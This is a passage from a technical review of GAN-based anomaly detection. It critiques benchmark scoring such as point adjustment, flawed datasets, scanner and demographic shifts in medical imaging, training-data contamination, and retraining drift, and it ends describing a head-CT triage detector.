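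The comparison with older methods is weaker than it looks. On SWaT, k-nearest neighbours, which scores a reading by its distance from similar ones, had a precision of 7.8%, whereas flagging readings at random would have given 12%. The plain autoencoder is a stronger baseline, with an F1 of 0.61 on SWaT and 0.34 on WADI. Its precision and recall on WADI are both 34.35%, which happens when a detector flags exactly as many readings as there are anomalies. MAD-GAN's F1 lead of 0.03 on WADI could disappear if the autoencoder's threshold were also chosen to maximise F1.

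### TadGAN on spacecraft telemetry and other signals

TadGAN adds a second critic to the encoder, generator and Wasserstein critic described earlier. This critic compares the encoder's latent codes with random ones. Training also penalises the difference between each window and its reconstruction. Geiger and colleagues trained a separate model on each of 492 signals from 11 datasets, using windows of 100 readings.

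Two of the datasets come from NASA. One has 27 signals from the Curiosity rover, part of the Mars Science Laboratory (MSL) mission, with 36 labelled anomalies. The other has 53 signals from the Soil Moisture Active Passive (SMAP) satellite, with 67 labelled anomalies. Four more datasets come from Yahoo, and three of these are artificial. Another five come from the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which includes data on cloud servers and tweets.

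The older methods in the comparison include ARIMA, a 1970s model that predicts each reading from earlier readings and recent prediction errors. A large error suggests an anomaly. An LSTM network can make the same kind of prediction.

| Detector | F1 on MSL | F1 on SMAP | Average F1 on all 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TadGAN, best of ten scores for each dataset | 0.623 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| TadGAN, the one score its developers recommend | 0.623 | 0.680 | 0.629 |
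| LSTM prediction | 0.460 | 0.690 | 0.623 |
| ARIMA | 0.492 | 0.420 | 0.599 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.507 | 0.672 | 0.549 |
| Autoencoder with fully connected layers | 0.507 | 0.700 | 0.353 |
| MAD-GAN | 0.111 | 0.128 | 0.350 |

The published average of 0.700 (the individual values average 0.693) is the best-of-ten result discussed earlier. With the recommended score on every dataset, TadGAN's average is only 0.006 higher than LSTM prediction's and 0.03 higher than ARIMA's. TadGAN beats ARIMA on six of the eleven datasets and LSTM prediction on five. It does better on the rover data, but LSTM prediction and a simple autoencoder both have a slightly higher F1 on the satellite data. ARIMA is clearly better on two artificial Yahoo datasets in which nearly all the anomalies are single readings, scoring 0.815 against TadGAN's 0.631 on one and 0.703 against 0.497 on the other.

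MAD-GAN's score of 0.350 is far below its published result on SWaT, and it did worse than ARIMA on every dataset. These results may understate what MAD-GAN can do, because the developers of a rival detector ran the test and most of the signals record a single quantity, whereas MAD-GAN was designed to use relations among many sensors. Still, its good result on data from one water plant did not carry over to other kinds of sensor data.

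Geiger and colleagues count an anomaly as detected if any alarm overlaps it, and count a false alarm only when an alarm overlaps no anomaly. A single alarm covering an entire signal would therefore get a perfect F1 score if the signal contained any anomalies, even though it would be useless to an operator.

TadGAN flags a reading only if its score is more than four standard deviations above the average in a stretch covering a third of the signal. At most 1 in 17 of any set of numbers can be that far above their average, so each time TadGAN checks a stretch, it can flag at most about 6% of the readings in it. But the average SMAP anomaly lasts 816 readings, about 23% of such a stretch. TadGAN would often mark only part of a long fault, so a spacecraft operator could not rely on it to show how long the fault lasted.

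The published F1 score also doesn't show how many anomalies TadGAN missed. On SMAP, a score of about 0.70 could mean that TadGAN detected 47 of the 67 anomalies with 20 false alarms, or 60 with 44 false alarms.

### Vibrations of a steel frame and a bridge

GANs can also monitor buildings and bridges, because damage changes how they vibrate. In *System-reliability based multi-ensemble of GAN and one-class joint Gaussian distributions*, Soleimani-Babakamali, Sepasdar and colleagues (2021) tested such a detector on a four-storey steel frame in a Canadian laboratory. Fifteen sensors recorded the frame's vibrations while it was intact and after researchers removed braces in 20 combinations.

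The detector built by Soleimani-Babakamali and colleagues converts each second of vibration into the strengths of its frequencies and trains a GAN on 100 such seconds. It then checks windows of 10, 20 or 40 seconds and raises an alarm when the discriminator rates most of a window as unusual, or when a weaker signal from the discriminator coincides with one from a simple statistical model. The researchers set the thresholds without examples of damage, choosing values at which the generator's own output would almost never raise an alarm. This works only if generated vibrations vary at least as much as real ones. After mode collapse they would vary less, and the thresholds would probably be too low.

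The detector found all 20 kinds of damage without delay at each window length. With 10-second windows, it raised 3 false alarms in 1,818 windows, and with longer windows it raised one. The recordings lasted only about five hours, so three false alarms amount to about 14 a day. A stricter threshold reduced the false alarms from three to two but delayed the detection of two kinds of damage.

In these tests, the detector retrained after each discovery, using the damaged frame as its new baseline. A simpler version compared everything with the intact frame and raised no false alarms, but the intact frame was recorded for only 17 minutes, which left about 47 windows of 20 seconds after training. With no false alarms in 47 independent windows, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%.

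Soleimani-Babakamali and colleagues also tested the detector on data from the Z24 bridge in Switzerland, which engineers damaged in stages before its demolition. They report that it identified all the damage with few or no false alarms. This test is closer to real use than one on a laboratory frame, but they first removed the channels of faulty sensors by hand, and the undamaged reference data covered only about 11 minutes.

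Both tests are good evidence that the detector responds to physical damage, though most of the damage was substantial. The tests are too short to establish a false alarm rate for a structure monitored for years.

### Point adjustment

Many studies of sensor data use a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any reading within an anomaly, the rule counts every reading in that anomaly as detected, but it still counts false alarms one reading at a time. *Unsupervised anomaly detection in time-series* (Mejri, Lopez-Fuentes and colleagues, 2022) traces the rule to a 2018 study by Xu and colleagues.

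The idea behind it is sensible. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* that a single alert can be enough to make someone investigate. An operator who receives one doesn't need another every second until the fault ends.

A detector can easily hit a long anomaly by chance. Suppose it flags 1% of readings at random. Its chance of missing all 300 readings of an anomaly is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so it flags at least one of them about 95% of the time and then gets credit for all 300.

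Suppose this anomaly is the only one in a signal of 10,000 readings. The random detector flags about 3 readings inside it and 97 outside. The table gives the detector's F1 under several scoring rules, including two from *TimeSeriesBench* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of detectors for industrial use.

| Scoring rule | Credit for the anomaly | F1 of the random detector |
|---|---|---|
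| Each reading counts separately | 3 of 300 readings | 0.015 |
| Point adjustment | All 300 readings | 0.86 |
| The whole anomaly counts as one event | 1 event | 0.02 |
| The anomaly's weight grows with the logarithm of its length | A weight of 5.7 | 0.11 |

Point adjustment raises the F1 so much because it multiplies the credit for one lucky hit by the length of the anomaly, while each false alarm still counts only once. Counting the anomaly as one event removes this imbalance. Si and colleagues prefer the logarithmic weight because long anomalies are often more serious. They propose a time limit so that a very late alarm earns no credit.

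The effect would be even larger on data from the water plant, SWaT. Its 36 attacks average about 1,500 readings each. If they were all that long, flagging 0.5% of readings at random would hit nearly every attack and give a point-adjusted F1 of about 0.98. MAD-GAN's best F1 is 0.77, but Mejri and colleagues list it among the studies that did not use point adjustment, so comparing the two scores directly would misleadingly make random flagging look better than the GAN.

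Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, demonstrated the problem both mathematically and experimentally. They found that random anomaly scores could easily match the best published detectors under point adjustment, so rankings based on point adjustment can be misleading. They also found that an untrained model performed about as well as existing methods even without point adjustment, which is more worrying because changing the scoring rule does not solve that problem.

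Scoring each reading separately has its own faults. In an example from *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023), a detector raises two short alarms, one inside a long anomaly and one outside it. Its F1 score is 0.17 when each reading counts separately and 0.95 with point adjustment. An operator would probably rate the detector somewhere in between, since it found the only real event but half of its alarms were false.

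### Flawed test data

Results on poor test data are unreliable even when the scoring rule is sound. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2021), Wu and Keogh examined popular datasets from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and others. They concluded that most of the individual signals had at least one of four flaws and that much of the field's apparent progress might not be real.

Sørbø and Ruocco summarise the flaws. Some anomalies are trivial to detect, which Wu and Keogh define as detectable with one line of ordinary code. Some signals contain unrealistically many anomalies, and some labels are wrong. Anomalies also tend to come near the end of a signal, so a detector could do well just by flagging the last readings.

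All eleven of TadGAN's datasets come from the three sources named above, and Geiger and colleagues' summary of the data supports part of the criticism. A third of the anomalous readings in the SMAP data, and just over half of those in the Yahoo data from real computing systems, are more than four standard deviations from the signal's average. Fixed upper and lower limits would catch these readings without a neural network. Si and colleagues also note that on Yahoo's data, measuring the change from one reading to the next can perform about as well as more advanced methods. Five other datasets, including one from Amazon's cloud servers, are harder by the four-standard-deviation measure. Fewer than 6% of their anomalous readings are that extreme, and their anomalies last longer than a single reading.

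The water plant data also has an unrealistic density of anomalies. In SWaT's test set, 12% of readings were taken during attacks, and MAD-GAN's best F1 came with a precision of 99%. If only 0.1% of readings were taken during attacks and the detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 41%, which might still be good enough for a plant.

Researchers also prepare the same data in different ways. Each signal in the rover data combines one sensor measurement with 54 values that encode commands sent to the spacecraft. According to Mejri and colleagues, some studies discard the commands, some join all 27 signals into one, and most do not explain their procedure in enough detail for a direct comparison. Two studies that report F1 scores on MSL may therefore have run quite different tests.

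Wu and Keogh assembled a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, with 250 signals from fields such as medicine, sport and robotics. Each signal contains exactly one anomaly, which typically occupies about 0.3% of the readings, so a detector can be judged by whether it locates that anomaly. The archive avoids several of the old flaws, but each signal records only one quantity. It therefore can't test whether a GAN detects an attack from a changed relation between two sensors, which is what MAD-GAN was mainly designed to do.

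### Simple methods and recent benchmarks

Recent comparisons focus more on simple methods but offer little direct evidence about GANs. Mejri and colleagues tested nine detectors under one protocol on SWaT, both NASA datasets, the UCR archive and artificial signals. The nine included ARIMA and an isolation forest but neither MAD-GAN nor TadGAN. The closest to a GAN was USAD, an autoencoder with adversarial training. The team trained each model five times to measure how much its results varied, and concluded that traditional machine-learning methods remain relevant.

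Si and colleagues compared 17 methods on signals that each record one quantity. They tested whether one model could monitor many signals, and whether it could handle a signal that was not in its training data. Both abilities matter because training a separate model for each signal, as TadGAN does, takes a lot of resources when there are tens of thousands of sensors. Variational autoencoders did well on anomalies with an unusual pattern over time. Large general-purpose models for time series struggled to beat methods designed for anomaly detection.

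Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues went further in *Position* (2024), arguing that researchers had put too much effort into new designs that brought no real improvement. They proposed simple baselines whose results challenge the need for complex models. They want the field to concentrate on better datasets and on testing whether complex methods are useful. Their argument covers deep learning in general, but TadGAN's narrow lead over ARIMA fits it well.

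*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, a 2026 conference paper, states that it is still unclear which methods perform best and attributes this largely to flawed evaluation. Plant operators considering a GAN should therefore first test ARIMA or a similar method on their own data. If the GAN does only slightly better, the improvement probably doesn't justify the extra training and less predictable results.

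### Replacement measures and the best of several runs

Researchers have proposed many replacements for point adjustment. Kim and colleagues' version credits a whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least a chosen percentage of it. *Affiliation F1* scores alarms by how close in time they are to the nearest anomaly. *Volume under the surface* (VUS) averages performance over all thresholds and over a range of tolerances for alarms just before or after an anomaly. Its two versions, VUS-ROC and VUS-PR, extend AUROC and AUPRC.

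In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether fake detectors could score well on point adjustment and 11 measures meant to replace it. The fakes included random noise, slowly drifting random scores and regular spikes, none of which used the data. Lyu made 41 attempts on each signal, and a measure failed on a signal if an attempt reached 90% of the score of the best of six real detectors. The table shows the share of failures on the UCR archive for a single attempt and for the best of several.

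| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Credit only if half the anomaly is flagged | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| AUPRC | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

For a single run, all the replacements worked reasonably well. The results changed when Lyu kept only the best of several attempts, like a developer who trains a model from many random starts and reports the most successful one. With the best of just three attempts, affiliation F1 failed on a quarter of the signals. With 41 attempts, it did worse than point adjustment, which failed on about 76%.

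A simple case shows why AUROC and AUPRC differ. Suppose a random score drifts so slowly that it stays almost constant during the signal's only anomaly. AUROC is then the share of normal readings with a lower score, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best of ten such attempts averages about 0.91. But if the anomaly makes up 0.34% of readings and 9% of normal readings score higher, precision is below 4% when the detector flags the anomaly. AUPRC therefore stays close to zero unless an attempt is extremely lucky.

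Lyu found the same general pattern on the NASA data, but not on every dataset. On a set of server measurements, the real detectors performed so well that random attempts rarely came close. On Numenta's data, even VUS-PR failed on 25% of the signals at 41 attempts. Lyu recommends AUPRC and related measures and asks researchers to report how many runs they made. The tests did not include SWaT or WADI.

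VUS-PR also has a weakness that does not depend on choosing the best run, because a wider tolerance around each anomaly makes random alarms more likely to receive credit. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this on 870 signals in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*. The average score of a random detector rose from 0.03 with no tolerance to 0.16 with tolerances of up to 128 readings. Their version of the measure, which chooses the tolerance for each anomaly by comparison with a random detector, reduced the score to 0.04. They had an interest in this result because they developed the new measure, and no independent test like Lyu's has yet covered it.

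Choosing the best run is a particular concern for GANs because their results vary widely during training. MAD-GAN's ten window lengths and 100 passes through the data give up to 1,000 versions to choose from, even with a fixed threshold. TadGAN's highest average comes from ten scores per dataset. Lyu argues that picking the best run inflates the results of a detector that performs better than chance at least as much as those of a random detector.

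Selection more likely exaggerated MAD-GAN's success on SWaT than produced all of it. When each reading counts separately, as in the SWaT test, the best of 41 random attempts came close to a real detector on only 10% of the UCR signals. A researcher could measure the exaggeration by fixing the window length, the number of components and the stopping point in advance, training MAD-GAN from several random starts, and reporting every result.

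## What happens when data change, training data are impure or an attacker adapts

Most benchmarks draw training and normal test data from the same scanners, network or plant, and from a collection that someone has already checked. In use, the data change as hospitals replace scanners, companies install new software and machines age, and nobody can inspect a million network flows by hand before training. In security, an attacker can also adapt to the detector.

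### Why a harmless change raises the score

Reconstruction error grows whenever the generator cannot closely reproduce an item, whatever the reason. If a new scanner produces grainier images, the error grows on every healthy pixel. If an operator runs a pump at a load that never occurred in training, there may be no latent code that gives the right combination of pressure and flow, and the error grows just as it would with a leak. A discriminator or critic score is unpredictable for unfamiliar items, so it could rise or fall for a scan from the new scanner.

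Such shifts cause errors when the threshold is fixed. Suppose healthy scans have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, diseased scans have scores with mean 3 and the same spread, and a hospital sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of healthy scores. A new scanner then shifts every score by the same amount.

| Shift in all scores | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | AUROC |
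|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |

AUROC stays the same because the shift does not change the order of the scores. A study that reports only AUROC at a new site would therefore miss the problem. A scanner that smooths its images could cause the downward shift, which is probably the more dangerous one because the detector misses most of the disease, while staff may welcome the drop in alarms.

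### Unfamiliar scanners

The clearest measurements come from *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, which trained eight detectors, none of them GANs, on healthy brain scans from six scanners. The benchmark set each threshold on a validation set that contained several diseases, then counted false alarms on three groups of healthy people. One group's scans resembled the training data. The other two groups' scans were taken at 3 or 1.5 tesla and came from a collection that probably included unfamiliar scanners. The training data contained few 1.5-tesla scans, which also tend to have lower image quality. The table gives the share of healthy voxels that five of the detectors flagged.

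| Detector | Familiar conditions | Other 3-tesla scans | Other 1.5-tesla scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.08% |
| ANDi | 0.38% | 0.58% | 0.48% |
| PatchCore | 0.03% | 0.47% | 1.84% |
| Feature autoencoder | 0.22% | 1.23% | 1.44% |
| IterMask | 1.7% | 14.2% | 16.0% |

All eight detectors gave more false alarms on both unfamiliar groups, though differences in age or sex between the groups may explain part of the increase. ANDi's false-alarm rate rose by about half at most, while PatchCore's rose almost sixtyfold.

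The same benchmark found methods of PatchCore's type robust to new scanners, but in a different test, which measured how well detectors outlined strokes. On the quarter of scans with the most stroke damage, IterMask, ANDi and Disyre did significantly worse when the scanner was new, and PatchCore did not. A detector can therefore keep its ability to outline large lesions on a new scanner and still flag far too much healthy tissue.

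The mechanism should also affect GANs such as f-AnoGAN, which score how much a scan differs from its reconstruction and learn to reconstruct from images made by particular scanners. The size of the loss may be different, since it varied so much among these eight. Published studies of generative detectors seldom measure this loss. Mahé and colleagues found that 18 of the 33 brain-imaging studies they reviewed used data from a single centre or institution. Eleven took their healthy training subjects from the same dataset as the patients used for testing, so neither the scanner nor the procedure changed between training and test.

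### Patients who are scarce in the training data

Healthy people also differ from one another. If few of the training scans show people over 70, a generator may not learn the ordinary shrinkage of an older brain, and mode collapse could remove it from the output. The detector then flags normal ageing as disease. In the brain benchmark, all eight detectors flagged more healthy tissue in older people, and more in men than in women. On one common type of scan, the feature autoencoder flagged 1.05% of healthy voxels in men and 0.60% in women, and Disyre flagged 0.14% and 0.10%.

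An age difference between healthy subjects and patients can also make a detector look better than it is. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning* (2022), the healthy subjects had a mean age of 45 and the patients with tumours had a mean age of 60. If ages in both groups are normally distributed with the published spreads, scoring people by age alone would give an AUROC of about 0.76. The study also trained its network to predict brain age, but comparing patients with healthy people of the same age would be a more direct check.

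In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) measured how the make-up of the training set affects detection performance for each demographic group. They trained 1,560 models on three large collections of chest X-rays, varying the share of women, older people or Black patients from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of images constant. They used two non-GAN detectors, a feature autoencoder and Reverse Distillation.

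Their measure, subgroup AUROC, is the chance that a random diseased patient from the whole population scores higher than a random healthy member of one group. A low value means that healthy people in that group tend to get high scores. Ordinary AUROC, calculated within each group, did not show the effect of the training mix. That would be expected if scores rise for both healthy and diseased members of a group that is scarce in the training data, as in the invented scanner example.

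A group's AUROC rose almost linearly with its share of the training data. Going from no women to only women raised the AUROC for women by about 0.09 on average, and the corresponding change for men was about 0.05. A developer could therefore train one model at each extreme and estimate the AUROC for any mixture in between, typically to within 0.01.

Training on equal numbers of men and women did not remove the performance gap between them. With a balanced training set from one hospital, the values were 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women, so a healthy woman outscored a random diseased patient 40% of the time and a healthy man 29% of the time. The gap was smallest when women made up 70% or 80% of the training images in two of the collections, and 100% in the third. In the main model, balanced data left no significant gap between Black and white patients. When the training set reflected the hospital's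 own patients, the disadvantages of sex and age compounded, with a gap between men and women of 0.085 among older people and 0.042 among the young.

Healthy women had more false alarms than healthy men in chest X-rays, but fewer in brain scans. A hospital therefore cannot use results from another part of the body to predict which group will have more false alarms with its own detector. Some of the gap in the X-ray study may come from errors in the disease labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports.

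Collecting more scans of the same kind seems to help little. In the brain benchmark, most detectors did almost as well with 92 training scans as with nearly 3,000. Setting a separate threshold for each group would reduce the differences in false alarms, but dividing patients into more combinations of age, sex and scanner leaves fewer healthy scans to calibrate each threshold. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, a review, cites a comparison of ten methods for removing bias on nine medical datasets, in which none did significantly better than the unmodified model.

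### Another company's network

Normal traffic at a bank differs greatly from normal traffic at a university, so a detector trained at one may flag much of the normal traffic at the other. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) trained detectors on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three. F1 fell by an average of 28% for unsupervised methods (an isolation forest and two kinds of one-class SVM) and by 56% for supervised ones. No unsupervised method worked well for every pair of networks.

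The smaller fall in F1 is some evidence that learning normal traffic transfers better than learning particular attacks, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The one-class SVMs' scores fell less than the isolation forest's, but they had started lower on the original network and so had less room to fall. A smaller share of attacks in the second dataset would also lower F1.

Supervised results show that a score from one network can be misleading. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest classified 95.1% of the records in UNSW-NB15 correctly and 99.8% of those in ToN-IoT. Its accuracy fell below 40% when it was trained on either dataset and tested on the other. In a two-way choice between attack and harmless traffic, always giving the more common answer would be right at least half the time. The accidental clues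 in UNSW-NB15 may have contributed, since a rule based on one laboratory's mixture of operating systems would not work elsewhere.

Some cross-network tests change only the attacks. *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) tested supervised detectors on attacks from other networks but kept the harmless traffic from the original one. Detection fell, while the false alarm rate stayed the same because the harmless traffic was unchanged. This test suits a company that wants to know whether its detector will catch attacks seen elsewhere. Changing the harmless traffic is the harder test for a GAN trained on normal traffic, but none of these three studies included a GAN. Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros leave testing their graph detector on unseen networks to future work.

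A GAN would probably degrade at least as much as the unsupervised methods, because its generator learns detailed combinations of fields. The generator can't closely reconstruct traffic that uses a protocol the first company never used, even if that protocol is common at the second. Retraining on the new network's traffic is the obvious remedy, but that traffic may already contain attacks.

### Anomalies hidden in the normal training data

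A GAN trained on impure data also learns the impurities. If 5% of the training items are attacks, the ideal generator produces attacks 5% of the time, and the ideal discriminator gives them a score of one half, like everything else. Reconstruction error may miss attacks even when their share is much smaller, because a single latent code that produces something close to the attack is enough to keep the error low. Mode collapse could give some protection by removing small groups of anomalies from the generator's output. A flood of nearly identical attacks is therefore probably more harmful than the same number of unrelated faults, which are harder for the generator to learn.

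Impure data can also make the threshold too high. Suppose a detector scores every attack higher than every harmless flow, and an operator sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on supposedly normal data. If 5% of those data are attacks, the top 1% of scores all come from attacks, and 80% of the attacks fall below the threshold. The detector will then miss about 80% of similar attacks, even though its AUROC is perfect.

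*Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) measured how adding attack records to the training data affected six detectors, including the GAN-based ALAD. The mixture of attacks and normal traffic in the test data stayed constant. Each figure below is the average F1 over 20 runs. The detector NeuTraLAD learns to recognise altered versions of the same record.

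| Attacks in training data | ALAD, KDD99 | ALAD, NSL-KDD | ALAD, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | NeuTraLAD, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.947 | 0.894 | 0.495 | 0.617 |
| 5% | 0.943 | 0.882 | 0.398 | 0.491 |
| 8% | 0.850 | 0.873 | 0.357 | 0.300 |
| 12% | 0.826 | 0.837 | 0.350 | 0.248 |

The KDD99 column again uses reversed classes, so its "attacks" are legitimate connections. The CSE-CIC-IDS2018 result is the most relevant, although the dataset's labels have known errors. About two thirds of ALAD's drop in performance on this dataset came with the first 5% of contamination. At 8% contamination, ALAD did little or no better than flagging every flow, which would give an F1 of roughly 0.33 to 0.39, depending on how the researchers divided the attacks.

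GANs were not unusually sensitive to contaminated data. On the reversed KDD99 test with 12% contamination, F1 fell by 0.12 for ALAD, compared with 0.24 for a plain autoencoder and 0.53 for DAGMM, another autoencoder-based detector. But the standard deviation of ALAD's results on that test rose from 0.03 to 0.13, so an operator who trained it once could get a detector much worse than average.

Nkashama and colleagues made their tests easier for the detectors by using labelled attacks to choose each threshold, which avoids the threshold problem described above. But the tests were also harsh, because the lowest level of contamination was 5%. A network with 100 attacks among a million flows would have a contamination of 0.01%, and the study does not show whether a level that low affects detection. Higher levels are plausible if training coincides with a flooding attack, or if a hospital trains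 on routine scans that nobody has reviewed. For brain scans, Mahé and colleagues cite a study in which detection was significantly impaired when 3% of the training images were diseased.

*Fascinating Supervisory Signals and Where to Find Them* (2023) also found that eight deep detectors generally did worse as contamination rose, except on two datasets where all eight had done badly from the start.

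AutoGraphAD, the graph detector of Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros, seems to resist contamination. Its average F1 over attacks and harmless traffic was 0.842 with clean data, 0.840 with 3.4% contamination and 0.834 with 5.8%. However, they used labels to retune it at each level and changed the version of the detector. With similar tuning, one version of the older Anomal-E improved from 0.800 to 0.861 as contamination rose. Contamination is unlikely to help a detector that much, so the choice of settings or differences between the training sets probably affected these results more than contamination did.

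### Cleaning the training data

A developer who suspects that anomalies are hidden in the training data can give suspicious items less weight or remove them. *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2023) trains the model in rounds and gives less weight to items that the model reconstructs badly. This can fail because the model may already have learned to reproduce the hidden anomalies, which then look normal.

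In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) try to remove anomalies from the training data before the model has learned them. Bopeto, their method, trains an autoencoder for only ten passes and records after each pass how closely every item resembles its reconstruction. This resemblance tends to change more erratically between passes for anomalies. An isolation forest picks out the items with unusual changes, the program deletes them, and the developer trains any detector on the rest. The method needs no estimate of how many anomalies the data contain.

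Masakuna and colleagues tested the cleaning method on ten datasets, including network traffic, heart recordings and photographs. With cleaning, ALAD's F1 rose on eight datasets and fell by 0.01 on two, with an average gain of about 0.06. The largest gain was 0.27, but it is listed under heart recordings in one of the paper's tables and under network traffic in another, so it is unclear which kind of data benefits most. Cleaning worked poorly once anomalies exceeded about 23% of the training data.

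The cleaning also deletes up to about a tenth of the normal items, even when the data contain no anomalies. In a million flows with 100 attacks, that could mean discarding up to 100,000 harmless flows to remove at most 100 attacks. The deleted flows are likely to be the unusual ones, which the generator needs in order to recognise rare but legitimate traffic. Cleaning can therefore reduce misses but cause more false alarms. Masakuna and colleagues suggest having a person examine the doubtful items, which is realistic for hundreds of scans but not for 100,000 flows.

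There is less evidence that a defence built into the detector works. Nkashama, Masakuna and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, added a penalty that keeps an autoencoder's latent codes close to a learned centre, and reported that this design resisted contamination much better than an ordinary autoencoder. But its figures on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are identical to those the 2022 study gave for its standard autoencoder, which already had a similar penalty, so they do not show that the new design is an improvement.

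### Deliberate poisoning and evasion

In a poisoning attack, the attacker deliberately contaminates the training data to make the detector less accurate, either in general or for one kind of attack. In evasion, the attacker instead changes the malicious activity so that the trained detector gives it a low anomaly score. The contamination experiments give a rough idea of the damage poisoning can do. Contamination with 5% attack records reduced ALAD's F1 by between almost nothing and a fifth, and 12% reduced it by up to 29%. Nkashama and colleagues picked those records at random and left them unaltered, so an attacker who chose records carefully could probably do more harm with fewer.

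Cleaning should recover part of the loss if the poisoned items behave like ordinary anomalies during training. An attacker who knows the cleaning method has a reason to make them behave differently, and Masakuna and colleagues did not test such an attack. Controlling where the training data come from is a more basic defence because it does not depend on recognising the poisoned items.

Neither the contamination studies nor the cleaning study measured evasion, and Masakuna and colleagues explicitly exclude it. Results on ordinary attacks still set an upper limit on performance against a capable attacker, who can always choose not to adapt. For a GAN trained on normal data, performance may be far below that limit, because the score measures only resemblance to normal traffic. Cleaning the training data cannot prevent evasion. Anyfantis and Barlet-Ros argue that graph methods are harder to deceive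 because they also use the pattern of connections between computers, but they did not test AutoGraphAD against an adaptive attacker. Adding a second detector that relies on different information, such as a list of known attacks, would at least force the attacker to evade both.

### Monitoring and the danger of retraining

After deployment, an operator can monitor the detector's scores without labels. In the scanner example, a hospital that examines 1,000 healthy people a month would expect about 10 false alarms. After an upward shift of one standard deviation it would expect 92, and after a downward shift of the same size usually none. Both changes are easy to notice if someone counts the alarms, and a sudden lack of alarms deserves as much attention as a sudden increase. More alarms could mean a new scanner or more disease, so someone has to inspect a sample of the flagged items to find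 the cause.

Misses are much harder to monitor. If a detector misses half of 100 attacks in a million flows, an analyst would have to examine about 20,000 unflagged flows, on average, to find one of the missed attacks. Slow changes can also escape notice when the detector's rule adjusts to recent data. TadGAN's threshold, for example, would rise if the anomaly scores rose gradually.

A detector's average performance can hide a group of cases on which it fails. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used software to find groups of visually similar images on which supervised classifiers did badly. On chest X-rays, accuracy was below 60% in some groups and around 90% in most. This gap did not appear when the researchers compared patients by recorded characteristics. In one group of skin images, with 721 negative cases and 17 positive ones, accuracy was 5%, so the classifier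 must have wrongly flagged nearly all the negatives. The same search could be applied to a GAN's errors, but it requires correct labels for a reasonably large sample.

When monitoring reveals a change, the usual response is to retrain the detector. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes offline training, which usually happens once, from online training, which keeps adjusting the model as data arrive. Online training lets a detector adapt to a pump's new load or harmless ageing. However, it also gives an attacker a continuing opportunity to poison the data, and the detector can learn to treat a slowly developing fault as normal.

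Suppose wear raises a machine's vibration by 0.2% of its original level each day, and a detector raises an alarm when the daily average is 10% above the average of its training data. If the detector is never retrained, it raises the alarm on day 50. If the operator instead retrains it every 30 days on the previous 30 days of data, the middle of the training period is never more than about 45 days old, so the daily average is never more than about 9% above the training average. After a year, vibration is 73% above its original level and the detector has raised no alarm. A retrained GAN would fail in the same way, because its generator would learn to reproduce the vibration of a worn machine.

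The operator would detect the drift by scoring new data with both the latest model and the original one, which was trained on a fixed set of early readings. The original model would also raise alarms for every legitimate change of load, so an engineer would need to inspect the machine before accepting its current behaviour as normal.

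## External validation and reader tests in medicine

Most of the medical results described so far come from stored images that the developers chose themselves. In external validation, a stricter test, researchers apply a finished model with a fixed threshold to patients from a hospital that had no part in building it. A reader test measures whether radiologists work faster or more accurately with the detector's output. *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) reports both tests for a GAN-based detector and is the best evidence on how such a detector might perform in a hospital.

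### A detector for emergency head CT

The detector is meant for triage, moving urgent scans to the front of the radiologists' worklist. Lee and colleagues trained it on 34,085 normal head CT scans from a large hospital in Seoul. They started with 197,038 scans and excluded about 80% of them by using software to search the radiologists' reports for signs of disease or earlier surgery. Nobody had to outline lesions, but every scan needed a written report.

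The model adds an encoder to StyleGAN2, the generator that Park and colleagues used for mammograms. For each slice of a new scan, the encoder produces an initial latent code, and a 100-step search improves it. A second 100-step search adjusts the random inputs that StyleGAN2 uses for fine detail. These inputs are flexible enough to reproduce a lesion, so the program masks any region that already differs noticeably from the reconstruction and fits only the rest.

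The anomaly score uses reconstruction error alone. For each slice, the program adds up the differences in brightness between the scan and its reconstruction inside the masked regions. It then expresses this total in standard deviations from the average for normal scans at the same level of the head, so a part of the head that the model always reconstructs badly counts for less. The score is the sum of these values over up to 32 slices.

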